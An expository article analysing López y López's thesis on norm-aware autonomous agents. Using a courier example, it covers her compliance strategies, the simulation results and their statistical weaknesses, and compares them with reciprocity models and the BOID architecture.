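López y López writes the revision of goals that follows each decision as one formula:

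goals′ = (goals ∪ ngs) \ (hngs ∪ brs ∪ hps)

Here goals′ is the new list, ngs contains the normative goals of the accepted norms, hngs the goals that those norms hinder, brs the goals that their rewards benefit, and hps the goals that the punishments for rejected norms hinder. The formula is the same for every type of agent because the strategies affect only which norms an agent accepts or rejects.

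The table shows which of the courier's own three goals remain on its list if it faces each norm separately.

| Norm | Goals left after complying | Goals left after rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| N1: give way to medical carriers | budget, rating | noon delivery, rating |
| N2: log every stop | budget, rating | noon delivery, budget, rating |
| N3: report fallen parcels | noon delivery, budget, rating | noon delivery, budget, rating |
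| N4: take the long route in school hours | budget | noon delivery, rating |
| N5: refuse late changes to orders | noon delivery, budget | noon delivery, rating |

Complying with either N1 or N2 removes the noon delivery from the list. Under N1 the courier loses the delivery, whereas under N2 the loading priority is supposed to secure it.

Suppose all five norms are active on the same morning. In López y López's simulations, each agent decides about all its active norms before revising its goals. A selfish courier would accept N2 and N5 and reject the other three. It would then lose its rating by refusing late changes, its budget to the fines under N1 and N4, and its noon delivery to the loading priority, leaving none of its own goals. Because it considers only one norm at a time, it gives up its rating to protect a budget that it will lose anyway. It would have done better to reject N5 as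 well and keep its rating.

The thesis's formal specification puts the steps in a different order. The agent decides about one norm and revises its goals before it considers the next, so the outcome depends on which norm comes first. If the selfish courier starts with N1, it refuses to give way and abandons its budget goal. It then has no reason to avoid the fine under N5, so it accepts late changes and keeps its rating, which is better for the courier but worse for the network.

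If the courier starts with N2, it logs its stops and removes the noon delivery from its list, since the reward, loading priority, is supposed to secure it. Giving way to medical carriers now hinders none of its remaining goals, and the fine for refusing threatens its budget, so it complies with N1. It then waits for the carriers and misses the delivery. An agent that kept a rewarded goal on its list until the goal was achieved would not make this mistake.

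The model is also too quick to drop a goal that a norm hinders. *Nu-BDI*, a later agent design that Luck co-wrote with Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and others, places the decision at the level of plans. Its agent chooses and adjusts its plans to comply with norms, and selectively violates norms when it could not otherwise reach its goal. Such a courier would look for a route that let it both give way and arrive by noon before giving up on either.

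### Limitations that the thesis acknowledges

López y López provides several strategies but no rule for choosing between them. In the closing chapter of her thesis, she observes that people generally follow norms that are good for society and carry no punishments or rewards, and that they follow them for their own sake. Her model gives an agent no way to recognise such norms and switch to the social strategy for them.

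Combining strategies does not solve this problem, because the model lets agents distinguish conflicting norms from non-conflicting ones, but not social codes from other norms. Giving up a bus seat to an elderly passenger is a social code, and for a tired passenger it is also a conflicting norm. The social-selfish agent stays seated, because standing would hinder a goal and no sanction outweighs that. The social agent stands, but it also obeys every other norm, however much it loses. Neither behaves like an ordinary person who gives up the seat but haggles over a parking fine.

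*Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) describes software in which a human controller sets how strictly an agent follows norms and can change the setting later, for instance to allow more risk during an urgent rescue. Glaze and Inclezan intend it mainly for policy makers, who could simulate how agents with different attitudes would respond to a policy and then revise the policy. This approach avoids having to teach an agent when to be selfish, but it works only if a controller is available and knows which setting suits the situation.

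The strategies also ignore the probability of punishment. In discussing taxes, López y López says that cautious agents consider both the possibility of punishment and its effects, but her formulas include only the effects. She suggests using probabilities in future work, but for agents that imitate others rather than for pressured ones.

Leaving out the chance of a fine affects the courier's decision about N5. If the courier weighted the loss of its budget by that chance, it would refuse late changes only when the chance was above 80%, because 0.8 × 5 equals the 4 it would lose by complying. At 50%, the expected loss would be 2.5 and the courier would accept the changes. However, adding probabilities would require a stronger assumption about importances. The strategies use importances only to rank sets of goals, but multiplying them by a probability makes sense only if a budget worth 5 matters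 one and a quarter times as much as a rating worth 4.

Later descriptions of such agents do include the risk of being caught. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) lists the likelihood of enforcement among the factors that norm-aware agents consider, along with goals and penalties. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), Cardoso and Oliveira designed agents that also differ in risk tolerance, which affects which contracts they enter, and in social awareness, which affects whether they meet obligations that do not benefit them.

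Two more limitations concern membership of a society. Agents cannot choose between societies, or decide whether to join one if they have no information about its duties and how it enforces them. López y López also recognises that some agents stay loyal to a norm after leaving the society in which they adopted it, but says that her models do not allow this. A courier that left the network could not keep giving way to medical carriers out of respect for the rule, although it might still do so to serve a goal of its own.

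This is unsurprising for selfish agents, which follow norms only for what they can gain or avoid losing. It is harder to accept for social agents, which she describes as following norms as an end in themselves. Social agents obey only as long as they have a reason to stay in the society, and most agents stay because it helps them reach their own goals.

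## Agents that decide by watching others

Three of the nine strategies in López y López's thesis, called "influenced" strategies, depend on what other agents have done. In simple imitation, an agent copies another agent to which the same norm applies. In reasoned imitation, the agent also checks whether others received the rewards and punishments attached to the norm. In reciprocation, an agent complies if the norm's beneficiaries once fulfilled a norm that benefited the agent. None of the three strategies uses H, P or W.

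To decide by watching others, the agent keeps lists of the norms that members of its society have fulfilled and violated, and of the cases that led to a reward or a punishment. It never removes entries, so an old violation counts as much as a recent one.

### Simple imitation

A simple imitator accepts a norm if at least one addressee has fulfilled it and rejects it if at least one has violated it.

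Suppose the courier uses this strategy for N4, the norm of taking the long route during school hours. Three other couriers have already faced this norm. Ash took the long route and received the commendation. Birch took the short route and paid a fine. Cedar also took the short route, and nothing happened.

Ash's record satisfies the condition for accepting N4, and the records of Birch and Cedar satisfy the condition for rejecting it. López y López joins the two conditions with a logical "or", so her definition allows either decision when both hold. A program that followed it exactly could take the long route one day and the short one the next, with no change in its records.

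The definition is flawed because a single example satisfies each condition. In a society of any size, almost every norm will soon have at least one agent that has fulfilled it and another that has violated it. Because the lists never shrink, both conditions then hold permanently. Her definition handles the two cases she mentions when introducing the influenced strategies, a norm that everyone has complied with and one that nobody complies with, but most norms fall between them.

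An agent can also copy its own past behavior. A courier that once took the long route has an example to follow even if no other courier has taken it, so the strategy covers habit as well as imitation.

López y López suggests a refinement in which the agent copies the majority of addressees. This gives a single answer unless there is a tie. In the courier's case, two of the three other couriers violated N4, so the courier would reject it.

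She does not say whether she means a majority of all addressees or only of those that have already faced the norm. Suppose the network has 100 couriers. If the imitators wait for a majority of all of them, 51 couriers must comply before the first imitator does. If only recorded decisions count, the first few couriers determine what all the imitators do. If the other 97 couriers were all imitators, each would copy the existing majority, and the network would end up with 99 violations and one case of compliance. If Cedar had taken the long route, 99 couriers would have complied and one would have violated the norm. The repair gives the agent a definite answer, but that answer may be weak evidence of whether the norm is worth following.

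### Reasoned imitation

A reasoned imitator decides whether to comply with a norm by looking at what happened to other agents that complied with it or violated it. According to López y López, the agent complies if it sees a complier rewarded or a violator punished, and rejects the norm if it sees a complier go unrewarded or a violator go unpunished.

Considered separately, these cases again conflict, because Ash and Birch give the courier reason to take the long route and Cedar gives it reason not to. Under her stricter formula for combining cases, an agent accepts a norm only if it knows of both a rewarded complier and a punished violator, and rejects it only if it knows of both an unrewarded complier and an unpunished violator.

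| What the courier knows | Simple imitation | Reasoned imitation, case by case | Reasoned imitation, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| N4: only Ash (complied, commendation) | comply | comply | no decision |
| N4: only Birch (violated, fine) | reject | comply | no decision |
| N4: only Cedar (violated, no fine) | reject | reject | no decision |
| N4: all three | both | both | comply |
| N1: all three, but no reward exists | both | both | reject |

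The formula gives one answer for N4 when the courier knows about all three, but it would again allow either decision if a fourth courier took the long route and received no commendation.

The formula also goes wrong when the courier knows only about Birch. López y López writes that agents that see an offender punished prefer to comply, but under the formula the courier reaches no decision. She makes rejection the default, so a courier that has just watched Birch pay a fine would take the short route itself.

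N1, giving way to medical carriers, carries no reward, so nobody can be a rewarded complier with it. The courier would therefore never accept N1, however many fines it saw. She acknowledges that the strategy works only for norms with explicit punishments and rewards. Of the courier's five norms, only N2 and N4 have both.

Timing causes a smaller problem. In the formal model, a violation enters the records before its punishment can, so every violator is unpunished at first. If the courier checks too early, it can't tell Birch from Cedar.

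### Imitation as a motive or as evidence

López y López gives two reasons for simple imitation. One is a desire to be like other agents, a motive on which several theories of human conformity depend. The other is that an agent in an unknown environment may have no better basis for its decision. If the network gave the courier full information about its norms and sanctions, the courier would stop copying others if it had only lacked information, but would continue if it wanted to resemble them. The formal definition includes neither reason, so it covers both kinds of agent.

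Imitating others out of ignorance is also difficult, because a newcomer is the agent least likely to have records of what they did. It would have to watch them for a while before its first decision.

Reasoned imitation differs from simple copying because the agent uses what happens to other couriers as evidence about whether sanctions arrive. In two of the four cases, it does the opposite of what it saw: it complies because Birch violated the norm and was punished, and it would violate the norm if Ash had complied and received no reward. Most of the other strategies don't use this evidence, because they assume that the sanctions written into the norm will be applied.

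However, the agent doesn't consider whether the sanction would affect its own goals. The fearful agent makes the same mistake, but this agent has at least checked that the threat is real. If Birch lost access to the drivers' lounge for not logging its stops, and Ash got loading priority for logging them, the courier would log its stops. Birch's loss would be part of the reason, even though the courier never uses the lounge.

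López y López suggests adding the probability of punishment to reasoned imitation, but an agent needs something to compare that probability with before it can decide. Suppose Birch and Cedar had both accepted late changes under N5, and only Birch had paid the fine. The courier could estimate a 50% chance of a fine, which is below the 80% needed to make it refuse late changes. An estimate from two cases is very rough, but reasoned imitation now lets a pressured agent learn the probability of punishment from others and compare it with a threshold set by its own motivations.

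The thesis distinguishes the two. One of its combined types is selfish about non-conflicting norms and uses reasoned imitation for conflicting ones. A courier of this type consults its own interests when deciding about N2 and N3, which hinder none of its goals, but ignores those interests when deciding about N1, N4 and N5, which hinder its goals.

### Watching punishments or predicting them

Boella and Lesmo proposed agents that simulate the enforcer's reaction to a violation and comply if they expect it to punish them. López y López argues that reasoned imitation is the better approach. A defender, her name for an agent that applies punishments, can act only after somebody has rejected the norm. She sees no sense in a defender intending to punish an agent when it does not know how that agent will behave. Punishments of past offenders have already happened, so they can serve as a warning.

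The objection fails. A defender can intend to fine the courier if it takes the short route, without knowing whether it will. Norms for punishing offenders have this conditional form in her own model. The courier could therefore consider whether the official responsible is likely to comply with such a norm.

A practical advantage of reasoned imitation is that the courier needs to know nothing about the defender's goals. But the method depends on somebody else breaking the norm first, so an effective punishment leaves less evidence to observe. If the fine deters everyone for a year, a newcomer will find no punished violators in the records and, under the formula, no grounds to accept N4. Old records can also mislead if the network has since replaced a strict inspector with a lax one.

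### Reciprocation and its conditions

A reciprocating agent accepts a norm if every beneficiary of the norm has fulfilled some norm that benefits the agent. It rejects the norm if any beneficiary has violated such a norm.

Suppose the beneficiary of N3, which requires couriers to report fallen parcels, is whoever was carrying the parcel. Ash once reported a parcel that the courier had dropped, Birch once drove past one, and Cedar has done both. The courier reports Ash's parcels and leaves Birch's on the road. Cedar satisfies both conditions, so the definition again permits either decision. Elm, a new courier with no history, satisfies neither condition, and the courier leaves Elm's parcels too.

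The condition requires every beneficiary to have helped the courier. The courier would therefore ignore a fallen crate that Ash and Elm were carrying together, because Elm has never helped it. A city-wide rule with thousands of beneficiaries would almost never meet this condition. López y López says the strategy is unsuitable for government laws and suits norms that have no assigned defender. A norm may also have no beneficiaries, and then the condition holds trivially. If N2 benefits nobody, the reciprocating courier logs every stop even though it owes nobody a favour.

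Elm's case shows a problem that Sen (1996) had already pointed out in *Reciprocity*. If agents help only those that have helped them, none has a reason to act first, so none ever cooperates. In a network of only reciprocating couriers, nobody would pick up the first fallen parcel. One social courier would be enough to start the exchange, but only with those it happened to help.

Sen also objects that one past favour shows nothing about what the next one should cost. Someone who spent five minutes collecting your photographs might then ask for a two-hour drive to the airport. His solution is to keep a running balance and leave the decision partly to chance. The probability of helping is

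Pr(help) = 1 / (1 + exp((C − β·A − B) / τ))

Here C is the extra cost of the favour, A is the average cost of the agent's own tasks, and B is what the agent has gained from the other agent minus what it has spent helping that agent. The constant β sets how willing the agent is to help, and τ sets how sharply its willingness falls as the cost rises.

With Sen's values of 0.5 and 0.75 and an average task cost of 4, an agent that owes nothing grants a favour costing 2 half the time, and one costing 4 about 6.5% of the time. If it has gained 2 more than it has given, it grants the favour costing 4 half the time. Strangers therefore sometimes help each other, which breaks the deadlock. Sen tested the rule on simulated delivery agents that could carry each other's packages, and found they came close to the best possible throughput and shared the work fairly.

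López y López cites Sen's paper, but her strategy is the simple version he rejects. She suggests weighing the importance of the benefits received as future work, which would address the airport problem but not the problem of the first move.

She partly addresses excessive repayment in an earlier chapter, on whether to take on another agent's goal in return for past help. One kind of agent there repays only if the importance of the goals it sacrifices stays within a limit. With a limit of 5, the courier would give up its rating (importance 4) to return a favour, but not its noon delivery (8). The strategy for complying with norms has no such limit.

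### Why an agent would return a favour

Reciprocation is more plausibly a separate motive than imitation is. N3 carries no sanctions, so nothing the courier could learn about fines or prizes would explain why it reports Ash's parcels but not Birch's. The courier could still be acting from self-interest if it reports Ash's parcels so that Ash will keep reporting the courier's.

In *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity* (2005), the economist Joel Sobel distinguishes instrumental reciprocity, which maintains a profitable relationship or reputation, from intrinsic reciprocity, in which people will accept a loss to return kindness or unkindness for its own sake. In one of his examples, an executive named Paul sabotages his company after his boss, Marsha, fires him. If Paul does it to influence how others treat him in future, he should be less likely to do it the older he is. If he is returning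 an injury, his age should not matter, but whether Marsha had any choice should.

A courier on its last day in the network is in the position of an older Paul. An instrumental reciprocator would drive past Ash's parcel without reporting it, but a courier that follows López y López's conditions would report it, because those conditions refer only to the past. In this respect her agent is an intrinsic reciprocator, but a crude one. Sobel's intrinsic reciprocators care more or less about someone's welfare depending on how that person behaves, and still weigh it against their own. They also respond to perceived kindness, whereas López y López's agent doesn't record why others complied. Elsewhere in her thesis, she treats repayment as gratitude and counts only help that carried no reward. The compliance strategy omits this restriction, so a greedy courier that helped for a prize gets as much in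 return as Ash does.

*Reciprocity* lists three possible reasons for returning favours: restoring a balance, liking those who have favoured us, and keeping up a profitable exchange, though it does not count the last as reciprocity proper. Profit cannot be the courier's reason, because it is the courier's last day in the network. To tell whether the courier wants to restore a balance or likes Ash, we would have to see what it does after repaying Ash. An agent that only wanted to be even could stop after one parcel, but López y López's agent never stops, because its record of Ash's favour never expires.

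## What happened in simulated societies of these types

López y López wrote a Java simulator to test intuitions such as that a society of rebels would fall apart, or that selfish agents would achieve more of their own goals than social ones. She simulated four of her agent types (social, rebellious, selfish and social-selfish), but not the agents that decide by watching others. Selfish agents achieved more than social ones when the two lived together, but a society made up entirely of social agents did better than one made up entirely of selfish agents. López y López and colleagues reported some simulations in 2002, and her 2003 thesis describes its experiments in detail.

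### How the experiment worked

The program creates ten goals and gives each a random importance between 0 and 1. It makes one norm from each goal and picks each norm's punishments and rewards at random from the same ten goals. It also lists pairs of goals that conflict.

In each step, the program activates some of the norms and chooses their addressees and beneficiaries at random. Each agent has up to three current goals and up to ten active norms, and decides which of those norms to fulfil. Punishments and rewards are always delivered. An experiment consists of five tests of 500 steps each, in which 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the norms conflict with the agents' goals.

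López y López simulated four societies with one type of agent and six with two types. She ran each two-type society in proportions of 25:75, 50:50 and 75:25, which makes 22 populations and 110 tests in all. She does not state how many agents a society had.

She used three measures:

- Individual performance is the share of an agent's goals that nothing hinders. An agent loses a goal if a norm it obeys hinders the goal, if the punishment for a norm it rejects hinders it, or if the goal depended on a norm that other agents did not fulfil.
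- Social contribution is the share of its active norms that the agent decides to fulfil.
- Normative expectation is the share of the norms benefiting the agent that others decide to fulfil.

The thesis defines a society's "norm effectiveness" as its average social contribution, and treats a low value as a sign that the society may collapse. Its formal definitions declare the three measures as whole numbers and use integer division, which would turn any share below 100% into zero. The program evidently did not do this, since the thesis reports an individual performance of 0.415.

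To see how the scores work, suppose all five of the courier's norms are active on the same morning and every other agent does its part.

| Type | Norms accepted | Social contribution | Goals lost | Individual performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellious | none | 0 of 5 | budget | 2 of 3 |
| Social | all | 5 of 5 | noon delivery, rating | 1 of 3 |
| Selfish | N2, N5 | 2 of 5 | rating, budget | 1 of 3 |
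| Social-selfish | N2, N3, N5 | 3 of 5 | rating, budget | 1 of 3 |
| Opportunistic (not simulated) | N2 | 1 of 5 | budget | 2 of 3 |
| Social-rebellious (not simulated) | N2, N3 | 2 of 5 | budget | 2 of 3 |

The rebel does well because its three fines all come out of the same budget, and the all-or-nothing accounting counts that budget as lost only once. The opportunistic and social-rebellious couriers satisfy as many of their own goals as the rebel and still fulfil some norms. This example covers only one morning and one set of norms, but it suggests that the choice of four types may have affected which strategy looked best.

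Individual performance also doesn't weight goals by importance. If N5 were its only norm, a selfish courier would score 2 of 3 whether it refused late changes and lost its rating or accepted them and lost its budget. The score doesn't reflect whether the courier sacrificed the less important goal, which is what its strategy is designed to do.

Rewards don't add to the score either, because a goal that nothing hinders already counts as satisfied. If the network dropped the fine from N5 and offered loading priority for refusing late changes, a selfish courier would refuse them, lose its rating and score 2 of 3, while a rebel would accept them and score 3 of 3.

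### Results

In the thesis's simulations of societies with a single type, rebellious agents satisfied the smallest share of their own goals, because nobody fulfilled the norms that others depended on. Social agents did better than selfish ones. Social-selfish agents also did better than selfish ones, both at satisfying their own goals and at fulfilling norms.

That last result follows from the definitions, because the two types differ only over harmless norms with no effective sanction. Social-selfish agents obey these norms, which loses them nothing and helps others, so a society of them can't do worse than a society of the other type.

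In mixed societies, rebellious agents always satisfied more of their own goals than social, selfish or social-selfish agents did. The gap between what agents contributed to the society and what they received from it grew with the share of rebels. In societies without rebels, social and selfish agents both did better when more agents followed social strategies. But the social agents always did worse than the selfish agents in the same society, and contributed more than they received.

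López y López concludes that no strategy is best in general, because its success depends on the other agents in the society.

### Why the rebels came out ahead

Simple algebra shows what settings would produce these results. Let c be the share of its goals that an agent loses by obeying every norm, p the share it loses to punishments by rejecting every norm, and b the share it loses when nobody else fulfils the norms that benefit it. For simplicity, assume that these losses add up.

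In a society of social agents, each agent satisfies 1 − c of its goals. In a society of rebels, each satisfies 1 − p − b. Social agents therefore do better if c < p + b. When the two types live together, both lose about the same amount through other agents' violations, so the rebels do better if p < c. The results for social and rebellious agents thus fit

p < c < p + b

The norms benefited the society as a whole, but the punishments were too weak to make obeying them worthwhile for an individual agent. If the punishments had been strong enough for p to exceed c, social agents would have beaten the rebels in mixed societies too. López y López varied the share of conflicting norms, which changes c, but she does not report p. Her list of conflicting goals also determines which punishments hinder an agent's goals, so p probably rose along with c.

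The punishments were probably weak because the program picked them at random. If each punishment hinders one of the ten goals, chosen at random, then 70% of punishments would not harm an agent with three current goals.

Under these assumptions, a selfish agent would comply with about 18% of conflicting norms on average, and with 51% of non-conflicting ones. It complies with a conflicting norm when the punishment or reward affects a goal more important than the one the norm hinders. This happens 36% of the time if the norm hinders the least important of its three goals, 19% of the time if it hinders the middle one, and never if it hinders the most important.

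These figures assume that either sanction is enough to make a selfish agent comply. If the program followed the thesis's formula, which requires both, the figures would fall to 2% and 9%, and the "selfish" agents in the experiments would have behaved almost like rebels.

The size of the society also matters. When no norms conflict with anyone's goals, neither obeying nor being punished hinders anything, so c and p are both zero. The thesis still reports that rebels were always ahead, possibly because an agent is not its own neighbour. In a society of two social agents and two rebels, each rebel has two social agents among its three neighbours, while each social agent has only one. This advantage would be negligible in a society of 100.

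### What the simulated agents could not do

López y López suggests that social agents who give more than they receive may move to other societies, and that the selfish and rebellious agents left behind would then do worse. The simulator couldn't show this because it left out the parts of her model that deal with power and membership, so no agent could leave.

The agents also couldn't respond to free riders. They recorded whether others had fulfilled the norms they depended on, but none of the four strategies used those records. An earlier simulation suggests that such information matters. Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998) found that agents who followed norms never matched cheaters when agents did not exchange information, but could compete with them once agents shared what they knew about each other's reputations. Retaliation did best in an evenly divided population but lost its lead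 in every uneven one.

Of the nine strategies in the thesis, reciprocation is the closest to retaliation, so adding reciprocators would have been a natural way to test whether rebels keep their advantage when others can withhold help from them. López y López says she chose her four types because they were the most common in related work, and she acknowledges in her closing chapter that she tried only a subset of strategies and populations.

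### The significance tests

López y López used t-tests to check that 500 steps were enough. A t-test estimates how often a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance if there were no real difference. She ran a society of social-selfish agents ten times for 500 steps and ten times for 800. The agents satisfied 41.5% of their goals in the shorter runs and 41.2% in the longer ones, with a p-value of 0.145. Because this was above 0.05, she concluded that the results were valid and statistically significant.

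This misreads the test, because a p-value above 0.05 means only that the test found no clear difference between the two run lengths, and one may still exist. More importantly, none of the tests she reports compared one type of agent with another, so they give no evidence that the differences between types are real. Her criterion also came close to failing for the society of selfish and rebellious agents, where the p-value was 0.054.

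Across the ten shorter runs, the share of satisfied goals had a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so a difference of several points between types would be unlikely to come from variation between runs. However, the program keeps the same goals, sanctions and conflicts throughout a test, and the thesis does not state whether the ten runs used new ones. If they all used the same set, the small variation shows only that one randomly generated set of norms gives stable results. The types might rank differently under another set, such as one with harsher punishments.

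### Later simulations

Later researchers adopted some of the strategies, but the work described here did not repeat the comparison between types. *JSAN* (Viana, 2012), a master's dissertation at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, presents a simulation framework with ready-made classes for social, rebellious and selfish agents. The framework extends Jason, a platform for programming agents with beliefs, desires and intentions.

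*The Development of Normative Autonomous Agents* (Viana, Alencar and colleagues, 2015) describes the most detailed application, a simulation of street crime adapted from an earlier model without norms. The simulation has 800 criminals, 400 police officers and 4,000 civilians, spread evenly over four areas of a city, and runs for 100 units of time. From time 39 to time 90, an event such as a circus makes one area more attractive to civilians.

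In the simulation, the police are selfish agents with a norm not to put civilian lives at risk. Officers who comply can travel faster, and those who don't have to travel more slowly. The officers' own goals are to travel faster, keep civilians safe and win a medal. Viana and colleagues report that the number of criminals in the busy area fell between times 39 and 90, and that assaults increased more slowly after the police began to move there.

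It is hard to tell whether the norm contributed to this. In the reported run, the police moved according to where they expected civilians to gather, which would have sent them to the busy area anyway. Viana and colleagues show no run without the norm, and none with social or rebellious police. The dissertation chapter on this simulation, *Cenários de Uso*, lists five scenarios but gives results for only one.

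The scenario would also be a poor test of selfishness. The norm requires officers to do something they already want to do, and its reward directly serves another of their goals. A selfish officer would therefore comply, just as a social one would. The norm would distinguish the two types only if it hindered one of the officers' goals, for example by requiring them to wait for backup while a suspect escapes.

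In the framework's other scenario, selfish firefighters decide how to evacuate civilians from a danger zone. The norm regulates the use of aircraft, and the firefighters choose ground vehicles instead, but again there is no other type of agent to compare them with. Viana and colleagues leave an experimental study to future work.

In *Human-inspired model for norm compliance decision making*, Criado, Argente and colleagues (2013) object that López y López's agents have no motive to comply with a norm when they know of no sanctions. The objection holds for her fearful, greedy, pressured, opportunistic and selfish agents, but not for social agents or simple imitators. Her simulations were unlikely to expose the problem, because the program generated punishments and rewards for the norms. Criado and colleagues experimented with their own agents, whose "personalities" differ in how much weight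 they give to self-interest, enforcement and emotions such as shame and pride.

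## Other ways of sorting agents by motive

López y López's types differ in what an agent checks before it decides about a norm. In BOID, an agent design from about the same time, types differ in which attitude takes priority when two conflict. The name stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, the design's four components. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) presents it as a design for agents that face more demands than they can satisfy.

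*A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) illustrates the idea with an agent that can afford only one of three things: settling a debt (an obligation), attending a conference (an intention) or going on holiday (a desire). It settles the debt. The next time it is in debt, it chooses the conference, and it goes on holiday only after the conference is cancelled and its mother offers to pay the debt. A friend in the same position tries to book the holiday first, and chooses the conference only when the travel agencies have sold out. The first agent ranks desires last and is indifferent between obligations and intentions, while the friend ranks desires first, then intentions, then obligations.

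### How BOID resolves a conflict

Each component is a set of rules of the form "if a, then b". Belief rules describe what the agent expects to be true of the world, and intention rules describe what it has already decided to do. The agent starts with a list of its observations, which nothing can override, and adds conclusions to the list. It may apply a rule only if the rule's condition is on the list and the opposite of its conclusion is not. When several rules qualify, it applies the one with the highest priority and checks all the rules again. It stops when no rule adds anything new, and a planner turns the list into actions.

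An agent's type is a ranking of the four components, and every rule in a higher component has priority over every rule in a lower one. Of the 24 possible rankings, Broersen and colleagues keep the six that put beliefs first. An agent whose desires overrode its beliefs would plan a long vacation while believing it could not get time off work, which they call wishful thinking. They write each ranking as a string of letters, so BIOD ranks beliefs first, then intentions, obligations and desires.

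| Type | What it means | Rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | beliefs override everything else | all six |
| Social | obligations override desires | BIOD, BOID, BODI |
| Selfish | desires override obligations | BIDO, BDIO, BDOI |
| Simple-minded, or stable | intentions override obligations and desires | BIOD, BIDO |
| Super-social | obligations override intentions and desires | BOID, BODI |
| Super-selfish | desires override intentions and obligations | BDIO, BDOI |

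The definitions differ slightly between the two papers. Dastani and van der Torre call an agent stable if its intentions override its desires, which adds BOID to the stable rankings. They explain selfishness in words as desires overriding intentions, but their formula has desires overriding obligations. The formula must be the correct version, because their list of selfish rankings includes BIDO, in which intentions override desires.

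Their worked example is an agent that intends to go to Washington for a conference. If it goes, it is obliged to take a cheap room, and it would like to stay close to the conference site. Its two belief rules are that a cheap room is not close and that a close room is not cheap.

| Step | Social agent (BIOD) | Selfish agent (BIDO) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No belief rule applies yet, so the intention adds "go to Washington" | The same |
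| 2 | The obligation outranks the desire and adds "cheap room" | The desire outranks the obligation and adds "close to the site" |
| 3 | A belief adds "not close to the site" | A belief adds "not a cheap room" |
| 4 | The list now contradicts the desire, so the desire adds nothing | The list now contradicts the obligation, so the obligation adds nothing |

The attitude that acts first changes the list, and beliefs about the consequences then shut out its rival. (The priority numbers printed with the example rank the desire above the obligation, so they fit the selfish agent and not the social one that they are supposed to describe.)

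The rules work in one direction only, so the agent needs both beliefs. In an example from Broersen and colleagues, the agent lacks the second. It intends to attend a conference, is obliged not to spend too much on it, wants a good hotel, and knows that a secretary has booked an expensive flight. Its belief rules describe which combinations of flight and hotel would save money, but they don't include the fact that an expensive flight and a good hotel together cost too much. Broersen and colleagues report that the selfish agent ends up with the good hotel and without the goal of saving money. By their procedure it should adopt that goal too, since nothing on its list contradicts it. The agent would then be trying to save money while choosing the two most expensive options.

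Two obligations can also conflict, and BOID handles this better than the social agent in López y López's thesis, which accepts both. Suppose again that the courier must take the long route under N4 but the shortest route because it is carrying medicines. If the rules have different priorities, the courier adopts the higher-priority obligation and drops the other. If they have equal priority, the courier builds two complete lists, one for each route, and an extra component chooses between them. Broersen and colleagues suggest several ways to choose, including at random, but say that all have drawbacks.

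They build complete lists because a choice may have consequences outside the conflict. In an example from Frank Dignum and colleagues, Al has promised incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris, and must tell Bob if he does not intend to do Bob's. Bob's task is trivial, but failing to warn him would make Al look unreliable. An agent that compared only the two tasks would miss this, because the duty to warn Bob arises only once Al has decided not to do his task.

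The main weakness of the classification is that it ranks whole components, while a person may put some obligations above some desires and other desires above other obligations. Dastani and van der Torre accept this and propose dividing the components into smaller ones. That works, but if the division is carried all the way, each rule has its own component, and the type is then just a list of the agent's preferences among its rules.

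### Two meanings of "social" and "selfish"

BOID and the thesis have two type names in common, and the courier's five norms show how much the meanings differ. If the norms are treated as obligations and the courier's three goals as desires, a super-social courier in BOID complies with all five norms, as the social courier does in the thesis.

The simple-minded social courier, BIOD, might not meet its obligations to give way to medical carriers and to take the long route. If it has already decided to deliver by noon, that delivery is an intention and outranks both obligations. Broersen and colleagues acknowledge that a social agent can violate an obligation if it earlier intended to do otherwise and is not open-minded enough to reconsider. In the thesis, no social agent rejects a norm it has adopted.

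The meaning of "selfish" differs more between BOID and the thesis. BOID does not use punishments to define its types, so the first example is a selfish courier with no beliefs about fines. Its desires rule out N1, N4 and N5. Nothing on its list contradicts N2 or N3, so those obligations are added to the list and the courier complies with both. The thesis's social-rebellious courier behaves the same way.

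Beliefs about fines bring it closer to self-interest. Suppose the courier believes that it must refuse late changes to stay within its budget, and that refusing them will hurt its rating. If it ranks its desire to stay within budget above its desire for a good rating, it refuses the changes and complies with N5. It still pushes past medical carriers, because it ranks the noon delivery above the budget.

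| Courier | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 | N5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOID, super-social | C | C | C | C | C |
| BOID, BIOD, already intends to deliver by noon | R | C | C | R | C |
| BOID, selfish, no beliefs about fines | R | C | C | R | R |
| BOID, selfish, with beliefs about fines | R | C | C | R | C |
| Selfish courier of the thesis | R | C | R | R | C |

The selfish BOID courier matches the thesis's social-selfish type when it has beliefs about fines. It never matches the plain selfish type, because a BOID agent fulfils an obligation unless something stops it, whereas a selfish agent in the thesis rejects a norm unless a sanction gives it a reason to comply. The difference appears only with N3, reporting fallen parcels, where the courier has nothing to gain or lose.

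For the same reason, no realistic BOID agent is rebellious in López y López's sense. Even if it ranks obligations last, it fulfils every obligation that doesn't conflict with its other attitudes. López y López's thesis has no counterpart to BOID's simple-minded agent, which breaks a norm only because of an earlier decision.

*BOID\** (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) extends BOID as part of a project on agents that make explicit why they adopt a future goal, prioritize it and form an intention.

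### Reasons for accepting and obeying

A courier that complies with N1 because its obligations outrank its desires could have any of several reasons for ranking them that way. Rosaria Conte, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Frank Dignum classified these reasons separately for accepting a norm and for obeying it. An agent may want to avoid punishment or earn a reward. It may want to avoid guilt or feel pride, which amount to sanctions it applies to itself. It may recognise that the norm comes from a legitimate source, or it may hold that norms deserve respect simply because they are norms.

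An agent can accept a norm for one of these reasons and obey it for another. The courier might adopt the network's norms because it accepts the network's authority, but give way to medical carriers only to avoid the fine. In the thesis, legitimacy does not affect either decision.

Castelfranchi (2013) argues in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing* that norms serve to give people goals they did not have in mind at all, as well as to rule out some of an agent's possible actions or choices. N3, for example, gives a courier that had never thought about fallen parcels the goal of reporting them. A list of forbidden actions would be a clumsy way to do this.

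In 1999 he had gone further and argued that a norm prescribes both an act and the motive for it, which is that the norm requires the act. The pressured courier, which refuses late changes only to protect its budget, would then do what N5 requires but not for the reason N5 requires. In the thesis it complies fully, because only the outcome counts.

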